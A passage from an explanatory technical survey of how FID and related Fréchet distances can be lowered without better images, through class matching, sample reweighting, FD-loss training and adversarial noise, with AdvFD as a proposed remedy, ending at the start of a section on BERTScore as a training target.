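- CLIP learned to match images with captions. Its distance fell by 0.3% to 2.1%.

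ResNet-50 has a different design from Inception but was trained to separate the same categories, so a set of images with the right mix of seat belts and bow ties by Inception's classifications also has roughly the right mix by ResNet-50's. SwAV and CLIP were not trained to separate these categories, and the distances computed from their features barely changed.

### Reweighting 250,000 candidates

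A 10% reduction in FID may be too small for a viewer to notice even when it is real, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues looked for a much larger one. They generated 250,000 candidate pictures and gave each a weight $w_i$. With $f_i$ as the features of picture $i$, the weighted mean and covariance are

$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \Sigma_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-\mu_g(w))(f_i-\mu_g(w))^{\top}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

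They put these into the FID formula and used gradient descent to find the weights that minimised it, which took about 100,000 steps and 48 hours on one processor. They then drew 50,000 pictures, using the weights as sampling probabilities and allowing repeats. The gradient changed only the weights, never the pictures or the generator. (Training a generator directly on a Fréchet distance puts far more pressure on the metric.)

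| Dataset | Original FID | FID after matching the top class | FID after reweighting | Change in ResNet-50 distance after reweighting | Change in SwAV distance after reweighting | Change in CLIP distance after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
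| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

On faces, FID fell by 66%, which would normally count as a major breakthrough in image generation, but the researchers saw no clear improvement in random samples. They also compared the 10% of candidates with the largest weights to the 10% with the smallest. Both groups had roughly similar proportions of realistic and obviously faulty pictures, so the method had not simply removed the failures.

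They call such changes, which alter FID without visibly altering the images, the perceptual null space of FID. They conclude that this space is large and that most of the reduction in FID came from changes within it. They asked no outside raters to compare the sets, and they accept that the images may have improved slightly. The CLIP distance fell by about 11% on cats and places, whereas in another of their comparisons, visibly better faces had a CLIP distance about 40% lower.

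Changing the distance formula while keeping Inception's features doesn't fix the weakness. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the same features without assuming that they follow a Gaussian distribution. Optimising only FID still lowered KID by 87% to 96%, so the weakness lies mainly in the features.

A further experiment found that each picture's few most likely classes account for most of the reduction in FID from reweighting. For each picture, the researchers made a list with a 1 for each of the picture's $N$ most likely classes and a 0 for every other class, then optimised the weights to match the means and covariances of these lists. The covariances record which classes tend to occur together, such as a suit and a bow tie. With $N=1$ the result was close to simple histogram matching. As $N$ grew, FID fell quickly and levelled off slightly above the value reached by optimising FID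 directly, while the CLIP distance hardly moved. Using classes from the middle of each picture's ranking had much less effect.

Veeramacheneni and colleagues repeated the reweighting on 250,000 StyleGAN2 faces and measured two newer distances as well as FID. One uses the features of DINOv2, a large network trained without labels. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), Stein and colleagues recommended these features in 2023 after finding that Inception's features agreed poorly with human judgements of modern generators. The other is Veeramacheneni and colleagues' own Fréchet Wavelet Distance, a fixed formula that splits images into frequency bands, computes a Fréchet distance for each band and averages the results. FID fell by 52.5% and the DINOv2 distance by 1.5%, while the wavelet distance rose by 17.8%. They suggest that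 the small drop in the DINOv2 distance comes from an overlap between DINOv2's training images and ImageNet.

### Projected FastGAN

A generator can also match the ImageNet classes without anyone intending it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network called the discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator can't tell from real ones. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) had the discriminator judge each image by features from EfficientNet, a frozen network trained to classify ImageNet images. The paper combined this discriminator with an existing generator, FastGAN, to make Projected FastGAN.

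The method beat StyleGAN2's best FID on photographs of churches after training on 1.1 million images instead of 88 million, which cut the training time from five days to under three hours. Sauer and colleagues had avoided using Inception in the discriminator because FID relies on it. But EfficientNet was also trained on ImageNet's labels, and ResNet-50's results show how much two such networks can share.

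On FFHQ, Projected FastGAN had an FID of 3.08, compared with 7.32 for StyleGAN2-ADA. Sauer and colleagues reported that some of Projected FastGAN's faces had wrong proportions and other faults. They also asked 28 people to compare pairs of nine-picture sheets and choose the one that looked more like the real data. On faces, StyleGAN2-ADA won 32% of the comparisons and Projected FastGAN won 5%, with most of the rest going to real photographs. Over all ten datasets, however, Projected FastGAN won 25% and StyleGAN2-ADA 15%, so the FID ranking matched people's choices overall but not on faces.

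Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared faces generated by versions of Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 that they chose to have roughly equal FID and similar variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were distorted much more often, and its CLIP distance was significantly higher. They believe the pretrained discriminator leaked information about ImageNet classes to the generator, which then reproduced the fringe classes more faithfully than the faces.

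CLIP features don't always reveal the problem. In Sauer and colleagues' tests on faces, distances based on CLIP and SwAV both favoured Projected FastGAN, as FID did. So did the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares small image patches without using a neural network. All three contradicted the human raters. These results may differ from the later study's because the tests used a different CLIP network and generators whose FIDs were far apart.

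Results from Veeramacheneni and colleagues support the leak explanation. They compared Projected FastGAN with DDGAN, a generator whose discriminator had no ImageNet training, and asked 50 volunteers to pick the real image from pairs of real and generated ones. The last column below gives the share of pairs in which volunteers picked the generated image, so higher is better. For the three distances, lower is better.

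| Images | Generator | FID | DINOv2 distance | Wavelet distance | Generated image picked as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Projected FastGAN | 6.36 | 685.9 | 1.388 | 20.0% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | DDGAN | 7.64 | 199.8 | 0.408 | 32.5% |
| Farm crops | Projected FastGAN | 4.68 | 171.6 | 1.442 | 50% |
| Farm crops | DDGAN | 26.23 | 232.9 | 1.357 | 57% |

On faces, FID favoured Projected FastGAN over DDGAN, although volunteers found DDGAN's images more realistic. Inception's most likely classes for Projected FastGAN's images were also distributed more like those for real photographs. To test whether the ImageNet labels were responsible, the researchers trained Inception on 40 facial attributes instead and recalculated the distance. The order reversed, with 5.60 for Projected FastGAN and 3.15 for DDGAN (lower is better). The network design and distance formula were unchanged,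 so the reversal came from what the network had learned.

On crops, the DINOv2 distance also favoured Projected FastGAN, although volunteers slightly preferred DDGAN. Retraining Inception didn't change the order of the two models. The researchers consider the crop dataset, with only 3,600 images, too small for the network to learn useful features.

### DDPM and StyleSwin

Class matching may also distort comparisons between generators that were not trained on ImageNet. Veeramacheneni and colleagues compared StyleSwin, a GAN, with DDPM, an early diffusion model that creates a picture by gradually removing noise.

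| Images | Generator | FID | DINOv2 distance | Wavelet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | DDPM | 19.10 | 341.8 | 4.697 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | StyleSwin | 23.26 | 255.4 | 1.528 |
| LSUN Churches | DDPM | 9.48 | 454.4 | 3.546 |
| LSUN Churches | StyleSwin | 3.19 | 436.0 | 2.835 |

StyleSwin scores better than DDPM on all three distances for churches, but for faces DDPM scores better only on FID. DDPM's faces matched the real photographs' ImageNet classes more closely than StyleSwin's did, whereas the two generators matched them about equally well on churches. This fits the class explanation, but the evidence is weaker than for Projected FastGAN. The researchers judged StyleSwin's faces to be better themselves, as their volunteers didn't rate this pair. A generator could also rank differently on faces and churches because it is better at making one of them.

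### Rechecking a result with SwAV features

Other researchers have since checked whether their own results depend on ImageNet classes. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (Muckley, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) describes an image compressor that matched the FID of an earlier system, HiFiC, with 30% to 40% fewer bits. Part of its training used VGG, another network trained on ImageNet's labels, so the gain might have come from better class matching.

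Muckley and colleagues recalculated the Fréchet distance with SwAV features on two sets of photographs. Their system still did better than the competing methods at every level of compression, so class matching probably doesn't explain the gain. Compression may also leave less room for class matching, because each output has to resemble a particular original. They add that a better FID doesn't guarantee that people would prefer their images.

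### Balanced classes in ImageNet benchmarks

A mild form of histogram matching is now common in research on generating ImageNet pictures. These generators take a class label as input, and an evaluator needs 50,000 pictures. The evaluator can choose each label at random, which gives each of the 1,000 classes 50 pictures on average, though the count typically varies by about seven. Alternatively, the evaluator can match the classes by requesting exactly 50 pictures of each.

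*AlphaFlow* (2025) reports that balancing the classes lowers FID by up to 10% for the same generator, while distances based on DINOv2 and CLIP barely change. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) re-evaluated earlier methods with balanced classes and found that FID improved for all of them. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) attributes the FID gap between balanced and random class sampling to chance variation in the number of images per class. Its formula predicted a gap of 0.438 for sets of 10,000 images, close to the observed 0.458.

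Removing this random variation is reasonable if everyone does it, but it isn't fair to compare one method's score on balanced classes with another's on random classes. A difference of up to 10% matters in a field where scores still appear in paper titles, such as *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026). Some researchers now also report a second distance. For instance, *Improved Training of Strong Stochastic Flow Maps* (2026) uses balanced classes and reports both FID and the DINOv2 distance.

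### Where FID remains useful

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID useful. They wrote in 2022 that high values are a fairly reliable sign of failed training and that FID is highly dependable for following a training run's progress. They also thought that when a developer only adjusts a model's settings, a lower FID generally means better pictures. They cited conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, which is considerable experience but not a controlled test. They warned about using FID to compare substantially different designs or training methods, especially when one uses ImageNet pretraining. In those cases, they advised checking any gain with features from a network that never learned ImageNet's labels.

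Later work has found exceptions even when only the settings change. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model. Using more denoising steps reduces the numerical error in each picture. It also raised the pictures' scores on ImageReward, a preference model, but worsened their FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. ImageReward is a learned metric too, so its higher scores don't prove that people would prefer the pictures. Still, a developer who tuned the number of steps by FID would have chosen the less accurate setting.

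Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from separate directions in the feature space. One direction accounted for 24% of the total at 50 steps and for two thirds of the increase from 15 to 50 steps. Using CLIP, they found that this direction runs roughly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. COCO's photographs tend to be cluttered, so FID rose as the model's pictures became simpler with more steps.

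In this case, switching to a network trained without ImageNet labels isn't enough. The largest direction in DINOv2's features had a similar meaning and accounted for 14% of that distance. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) likewise found that how distance relates to picture quality depends on which real images are used, whether the calculation uses FID, KID or DINOv2 features.

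Veeramacheneni and colleagues found a similar conflict among four versions of Stable Diffusion. The oldest, version 1.5, scored best on both FID and the DINOv2 distance, but users of a public leaderboard rated it at 14% and version 3.5 at 61%. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose because the users judged different images from those used to compute the distances.

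## Training image generators directly on Fréchet distance

The reweighting experiment left the generator unchanged, but a developer can also train the generator itself to lower FID. In April 2026, *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues) made such training practical with a method called FD-loss. Generators trained with it reached a lower FID than real photographs, and in many cases their pictures improved too. Later work found that similar training can lower FID while visibly damaging the pictures.

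### Why FID was impractical as a loss

Every term in the FID formula is differentiable, so in principle a developer can train a generator on its gradient. The obstacle was the number of images needed. The covariance matrix of Inception's 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and evaluators use around 50,000 images to estimate it, but a training step usually processes 64 to 1,024. The features of 1,024 images can vary in at most 1,023 directions, so their covariance is zero across the other half of the feature space, regardless of the generator.

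Differentiating through 50,000 images at every step would solve this, but it takes too much compute for most developers. Two attempts from 2020 computed the distance within a single batch instead. Yang and colleagues tried this on pMF-B, a generator with 118 million parameters that generates an ImageNet image in a single pass. With batches of 1,024, training on FID worsened it from 3.31 to 3.84.

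### How FD-loss works

FD-loss measures the distance on a large set of images but computes the gradient on a small one. It starts from a generator that already works and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real images' features once. Training needs no real images after that.
2. Fill a queue with the features of, say, 50,000 images from the starting generator.
3. Generate a batch of 1,024 new images, add their features to the queue and drop the oldest 1,024.
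4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the whole queue and the real images.
5. Differentiate this distance with respect to the new images only, treating the older features as constants, and update the generator.
6. Repeat from step 3.

The older features come from slightly earlier versions of the generator, so a longer queue gives a steadier estimate but a more outdated one. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B for 50 epochs, a queue of 5,000 images gave an FID of 1.05, one of 50,000 gave 0.89 and one of 500,000 gave 1.22.

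The second version of the method replaces the queue with moving averages. At step $t$ it updates the mean $\mu_g$ and the second moment $M_g$ (the average of $ff^{\top}$ over feature vectors $f$), then recovers the covariance:

$$\mu_g^{(t)}=\beta\,\mu_g^{(t-1)}+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}^{(t)}$$

$$M_g^{(t)}=\beta\,M_g^{(t-1)}+(1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}^{(t)}$$

$$\Sigma_g^{(t)}=M_g^{(t)}-\mu_g^{(t)}\mu_g^{(t)\top}$$

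With $\beta=0.999$, the moving average brought FID down to 0.81 without storing any features. Yang and colleagues attribute the longest queue's poor result to outdated features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mean age of the features in the moving average is about 1,000 batches, while the 500,000-image queue holds fewer than 500 batches.

*Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) makes it easier to see what such a gradient rewards. It scores each image by how fast FID would fall if the generator produced slightly more images like it. With only one feature $f$, the score is

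$$r(f)=2(\mu_r-\mu_g)(f-\mu_g)+\left(\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_g}-1\right)\left((f-\mu_g)^2-\sigma_g^2\right)$$

In the earlier example, seat belts appear in 20% of real photographs and 10% of generated pictures. A generated picture with a seat belt scores +0.42 and one without scores about −0.05, however realistic either is. The full FID uses 2,048 features, many of which depend on how the picture looks, so the gradient can also improve pictures. The outcome depends on whether adding seat belts or improving the pictures lowers the distance more easily.

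### Generated images that beat photographs

ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are not in its training set, have an FID of 1.68 when measured against that set. Several generators had scored lower than this before FD-loss, and the largest models that Yang and colleagues trained on Inception features reached 0.72. People can still tell the generated images from real photographs, so a lower FID does not always mean more realistic images.

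The researchers therefore measured the Fréchet distance in several feature spaces. Raw distances differ by orders of magnitude between networks, so they divided each one by the distance for the validation photographs. For a network $\phi$, generated images $G$, training images $T$ and validation images $V$,

$$\text{FDr}_{\phi}(G)=\frac{\text{FD}_{\phi}(G,T)}{\text{FD}_{\phi}(V,T)},\qquad \text{FDr}^6(G)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\text{FDr}_{\phi_i}(G)$$

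Lower scores are better, and the validation photographs score exactly 1. The six networks are Inception, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt-v2 (a newer convolutional network), MAE (which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images) and SigLIP2 (which, like CLIP, learned to match images with text).

FDr⁶ gives a very different picture of progress from FID. BAR-L, a strong earlier generator, has an FID of 1.01 but an FDr⁶ of 3.57. The formula weights the six ratios equally, but they contribute unequally in practice. For the original pMF-B, they range from 1.93 for ConvNeXt to 31.03 for SigLIP, and SigLIP and CLIP together make up two thirds of the total. FDr⁶ therefore reflects distance in image-text features more than its equal weighting suggests.

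### Training on Inception alone or on several networks

Yang and colleagues trained three families of generator for 100 epochs each. pMF works directly on pixels, and iMF works on a compressed version of the picture. Both need one pass through the network per picture. The third, JiT, normally needs up to 200 passes, but training with FD-loss turned it into a one-pass generator. The table compares training on Inception features alone with training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together, which the researchers call SIM.

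| Generator | FID before | FID after Inception | FID after SIM | FDr⁶ before | FDr⁶ after Inception | FDr⁶ after SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 15.65 | 22.48 | 5.53 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 7.66 | 10.18 | 2.65 |
| pMF-B | 3.31 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 13.70 | 10.66 | 3.50 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 8.39 | 6.01 | 2.45 |

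Training on Inception cut JiT-B's FID by about 80% but raised its FDr⁶ by 44%, while both metrics improved for pMF-B. The comparison isn't exact, because JiT also had to learn to generate images in one pass instead of up to 200. Before any training on Fréchet distance, the mid-sized JiT-L had an FID of 292 and an FDr⁶ of 215 with a single pass, so the training greatly improved its one-pass images. But one-pass generation doesn't explain JiT-B's poor FDr⁶ after Inception training, since the SIM-trained JiT-B also uses one pass and has an FDr⁶ of 5.53.

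The separate ratios for JiT-H show where the gap lies. After training on Inception, its Inception ratio fell from 1.18 to 0.43 and its ConvNeXt ratio from 2.52 to 1.92. Its MAE ratio more than doubled, from 5.65 to 13.21, and its SigLIP ratio rose from 11.91 to 20.70. The name of the ConvNeXt model file indicates that its developers fine-tuned it on ImageNet's labels. This fits the class-matching explanation of FID, since the improvement carried over to the other label-trained network and mostly not to the rest. (The CLIP ratio did fall slightly.)

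To compare feature spaces, the researchers trained pMF-B for 50 epochs on each of several choices. None of these runs used CLIP, so the CLIP ratio is a held-out metric for all of them.

| Trained on | FID | CLIP ratio | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
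| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP and Inception | 0.89 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE (SIM) | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID, normally a bad sign, but more than halved the CLIP ratio. Yang and colleagues judged that images from models trained on the newer networks had better object structure than images from the model with the lowest FID. They thought every trained version, including the one trained on Inception alone, produced better-looking images than the starting model.

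They point out that the convolutional networks, Inception and ConvNeXt, improved FID, while the transformers improved FDr⁶ more. Training labels may matter as much as design here, because both convolutional networks learned from ImageNet's categories.

Adding Inception to SigLIP restored a low FID while barely raising FDr⁶, and adding MAE lowered FDr⁶ further. To keep one network from dominating, the combined loss divides each distance by its current value plus a small constant, and treats that divisor as fixed when computing the gradient. A 1% reduction in any of the distances then lowers the loss by about the same amount.

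FDr⁶ is a compromised measure of the SIM models because their training used half of its networks. Still, scores on the other three networks all improved. For pMF-B, the DINOv2 ratio fell from 10.13 to 4.65, the ConvNeXt ratio from 1.93 to 0.85 and the CLIP ratio from 23.30 to 9.81.

### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, in which seventeen participants cast 2,929 valid votes. Each vote compared two sheets of nine unselected pictures from the same ImageNet class. The voter chose the sheet with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a win for each model. The voting page hid which model had made each sheet and shuffled their left and right positions.

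In one part of the study, voters compared images from each SIM-trained generator with images its original version made from the same starting noise. They preferred the trained version in all three families. JiT's original version ran at the settings that gave it the best FID, so its trained version won with a small fraction of the original's passes. In the other part, voters compared three generators with validation photographs. The trained pMF-H did best of the three. Its FID of 0.77 is less than half that of the photographs, but voters still preferred the photographs.

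The first result is good evidence that a learned metric can be a useful training target, because people preferred the pictures from models trained with FD-loss even though it used no human ratings. The study doesn't show whether training on FID alone would have done the same, because every trained model in it used the three-network combination. Raters did not judge the Inception-trained JiT models, whose FDr⁶ had worsened.

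A vote on fidelity also misses gains in variety. After Inception training, pMF-B's recall, which estimates how much of the variety in real images a generator covers, rose from 0.52 to 0.67. Its precision, which estimates the share of generated images that resemble real ones, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Part of the lower FID therefore probably reflects greater variety, which a viewer can't easily judge from nine pictures of one class.

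FD-loss has since spread to other kinds of generator. Yang and colleagues used it to cut the number of passes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, needs to generate a picture from 56 to one, though they offer only sample pictures as evidence. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) applies it to generators that build a picture piece by piece and reports much lower FID. *ViRDM* (2026) extends the broader approach, matching feature distributions, to video.

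### Pushing the metric too far

In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B with 100 times the usual learning rate and added Inception Score as a second target. This learned metric is high when Inception classifies each picture confidently and the set covers many classes. The model reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for validation photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and its FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 50.66. Early experiments had repeatedly produced poor pictures with FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1, which is why the researchers began measuring other feature spaces.

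Changing the network doesn't remove the danger. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reports that training can push the distance in any single feature space below the level of real images while the pictures remain visibly fake. It therefore trains its generators on many networks at once. For evaluation, it uses a sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the features along one direction at a time. This distance is averaged over 14 networks and scaled so that real images score 1. Further training on many networks improved the SIM-trained pMF-H's score from 2.05 to 1.30.

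The study's claim that this gain can't be exploitation, because training never used the evaluation distance, is too strong. A new formula can miss the same flaws as the old one if both use similar networks. PickScore, a preference model also unused in training, scored the new pictures higher in 71.2% of comparisons. This supports the result, although PickScore is itself a learned metric.

How easily a metric can be exploited depends partly on the distance formula. *MIND* (2026) adjusted the pixels of generated images so that the mean and covariance of their features matched the targets. The changes were too small to see, yet they cut FID to 11.2% of its original value. The paper's own metric, which like the sliced distance doesn't rely on means and covariances alone, also changed, but much less.

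### Noise that lowers FID

The pictures in those experiments stayed visually the same, but in *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues lowered FID while making pictures visibly worse. They froze a pMF-B generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all of its pictures, with FID as the only objective. The pattern covered the pictures in fine-grained artefacts and lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, so a developer comparing the two sets by FID would have chosen the damaged one. The pattern alone caused the drop, because the generator and its pictures were otherwise unchanged.

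The team saw a similar conflict during ordinary FD-loss training. When they trained JiT-B on Inception features, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Gao, Zhou and colleagues call this Fréchet hacking. They attribute it to the fixed feature space, because training doesn't correct faults that the features don't capture, and the generator can drift further in those directions as training continues.

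They also show pronounced artefacts in samples from SIM-trained JiT-L models. This is consistent with the human study, in which voters only chose the better-looking of two imperfect sheets.

### A feature network that trains against the generator

The researchers' remedy is to let one of the feature networks change. AdvFD keeps the three frozen SIM networks and adds a fourth, $\psi$, which starts as a copy of Inception. Training then alternates between two steps:

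- In the generator step, all the feature networks stay fixed, and the generator reduces $D_{\text{static}}+\lambda D_{\text{adv}}$. The first term is the usual distance in the three frozen spaces, and the second is the distance in the space of $\psi$.
- In the critic step, the generator stays fixed, and an update changes $\psi$ to increase $D_{\text{adv}}$, so that its features pick up whatever still separates generated images from real ones.

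This resembles a GAN, but the changing network alters the features that a fixed formula uses to compare the two sets, instead of labelling individual pictures as real or fake.

The critic step has an easy way to cheat. If $\psi$ multiplies all its features by a constant $c$, the Fréchet distance grows by a factor of $c^2$, though the features have revealed nothing new. AdvFD blocks this by whitening, which rescales the features by the mean $\mu_p$ and covariance $\Sigma_p$ that $\psi$ currently gives real images:

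$$\bar{\psi}(x)=\left(\psi(x)-\mu_p\right)\left(\Sigma_p+\epsilon I\right)^{-1/2}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$, set to 0.001, prevents division by nearly zero. After whitening, real features have a mean of zero and a spread of about one in every direction. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 2 on real images, and its mean on generated images differs from its mean on real ones by 1. Whitening turns that difference into 0.5. If $\psi$ multiplies the feature by 10, the standard deviation becomes 20 and the difference becomes 10, but whitening still turns the difference into 0.5.

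The cancellation is only approximate, because $\epsilon$ isn't zero and the real-image statistics are running averages that lag behind $\psi$, but it is still essential. Without whitening, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its FDr⁶ to 58.50.

To test the method, Gao, Zhou and colleagues averaged the ratios for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three networks they hadn't used in training, and called the average FD-r3. In the table, FD-loss means training on the three frozen SIM networks alone.

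| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | FDr⁶, FD-loss | FDr⁶, AdvFD | FD-r3, FD-loss | FD-r3, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 5.53 | 3.92 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 3.24 | 2.01 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 2.65 | 1.80 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.89 | 1.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

The held-out average improved by 29% to 41% on JiT and by 6% to 7% on the two pMF models. JiT started with worse held-out ratios, so it had more room to improve.

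The critic is built from Inception, even though a fixed copy of Inception has an exploitable blind spot. The team argues that the problem comes from keeping the network fixed, because a network that keeps changing can start to detect a fault once the generator relies on it. Critics that started from SigLIP or MAE gave smaller gains on the held-out average (7.40 and 7.42 on JiT-B), as did an Inception network with random starting weights (7.63). The comparisons with SigLIP and MAE aren't entirely even, because memory limits allowed only small adjustments to those networks, while all of Inception's weights could change.

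Two controls on JiT-B tested whether the gain came from the extra network or the extra computing time. Adding the fourth network but freezing it gave an FDr⁶ of 11.02. Running ordinary FD-loss for as long as AdvFD took gave 7.70. Both are worse than the original 5.53, so neither an extra frozen network nor extra time explains AdvFD's result.

The longer run is weaker evidence that FD-loss gets exploited over time. If exploitation were increasing, the three trained ratios should have kept falling while the held-out ones got worse. The reported averages imply that the mean trained ratio rose from about 2.6 to 6.8 while the held-out mean barely moved, from 8.45 to 8.63, so the training seems to have become unstable.

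Gao, Zhou and colleagues tested only on ImageNet images at 256 by 256 pixels and reported no human ratings. Their claim that the images look better rests on the samples they show and on Fréchet distances in other feature spaces. AdvFD also takes more computing time in training, but the finished generator runs just as fast.

### When better samples get a worse FID

The metric also depends on the reference images that define the target, which adding feature networks doesn't address. Yang and colleagues noticed their influence when they trained Stable Diffusion on two different reference sets. The model's pictures tended to look photographic when the target was 3 million web photographs, but took on the style of GPT-4o's pictures when the target was 60,000 stylised images it had made.

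The same dependence helps explain why more denoising steps worsened Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID on COCO even as its ImageReward scores rose. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* tested this with six sets of reference images, using between 15 and 50 steps. As the number of steps grew, FID improved on two sets of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. It worsened on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain many kinds of scene, and hardly changed on MJHQ-30K, a set of images generated with Midjourney.

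The study's explanation is that FID rewards fidelity when the reference images are tightly clustered and variety when they are scattered. It measures clustering by the average of $-\log d_k(x_i)$ over the reference images, where $d_k(x_i)$ is the distance in feature space from image $x_i$ to its 80th nearest neighbour. A higher value means a denser set. Density explained 70.7% of the variation between sets in how FID changed with the number of steps. On FFHQ, a dataset of faces, precision explained 98.9% of the variation in FID and recall 67.2%, whereas on COCO precision explained 67.6% and recall 83.3%. If more steps make each generated picture better but the pictures as a group less varied, FID can therefore fall on FFHQ and rise on COCO.

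Density explained an even larger share, 82.7%, when the study replaced Inception with DINOv2. But there were only six sets, and much of that share comes from the contrast between faces and everything else. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO and ImageNet, so its FID should have risen more than theirs if density were the only factor, but it stayed almost flat.

Lee and Kim offer a more detailed account. FID equals the average squared distance that points must move to turn the Gaussian for the real images into the one for the generated images as cheaply as possible. If $T(x)$ is where point $x$ ends up, the contribution of a direction $w$ in the feature space is

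$$\text{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x-T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

FID is the sum of contributions from a full set of perpendicular directions, so comparing these contributions shows which ones change as the number of steps grows.

This calculation separates two effects of more steps on the same six reference sets. More steps shifted the average features of the generated pictures in a similar direction every time, towards simpler compositions on COCO. They also reduced FID slightly along many minor directions. On COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, the shift moved the pictures further from the reference set, which outweighed the small reductions. On faces, the shift moved them closer, so both effects lowered FID. On MJHQ-30K, the two effects roughly cancelled out, which explains why FID stayed about the same there, a result that density doesn't predict.

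Neither analysis used human ratings of the images, and both tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, which may generate faces better or worse than everyday scenes.

Fréchet distances for other kinds of output have similar biases. The standard distance for video uses I3D, a network trained to recognise actions. Lee and Kim added flickering blur to real clips and measured what share of the resulting distance lay along directions associated with blur and what share lay along directions associated with flicker. The shares were 66% and 27% with I3D, and 18% and 61% with the newer network VideoMAE-v2. The two sets of directions overlap, so the shares needn't add up to 100%. Training a video generator on the I3D distance would therefore reward removing flicker much less than making each frame look right.

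## BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT as training targets

BERTScore, like FID, applies a handwritten rule to features from a frozen network. FID compares whole sets of images, so a generator can match the averages even when individual images are faulty. BERTScore gives an optimiser less room to exploit the metric because it compares each output with its own reference. In published experiments, training on BERTScore has changed translations very little, whereas training on BARTScore or BLEURT has sometimes made translation models repeat a few phrases.

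### How BERTScore matches words

BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token on the other side, judging similarity by the cosine of their context-dependent vectors. The matching is greedy, so several tokens may share the same partner. For English, Zhang and colleagues take the vectors from RoBERTa, a 24-layer relative of BERT, using the layer that worked best on WMT's 2016 data. The usual score, F1, combines the recall $R$ (the average best match of the reference tokens) with the precision $P$ (the same for the output tokens):

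$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe" and a system writes "the drug is not safe". The cosines in this table are invented. Rows are reference tokens and columns are output tokens.

| | the | drug | is | not | safe | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| drug | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| is | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
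| safe | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Best match | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.88 | |

Recall is 0.94, precision is 0.892 and F1 is 0.915. The negation lowers the score somewhat, because "not" has no close match and shifts the vector for "safe", but the other words match so well that the average stays high. A correct paraphrase, "the medicine is harmless", could easily score lower. If its four best matches were 0.97, 0.87, 0.95 and 0.80 in both directions, its F1 would be 0.898.

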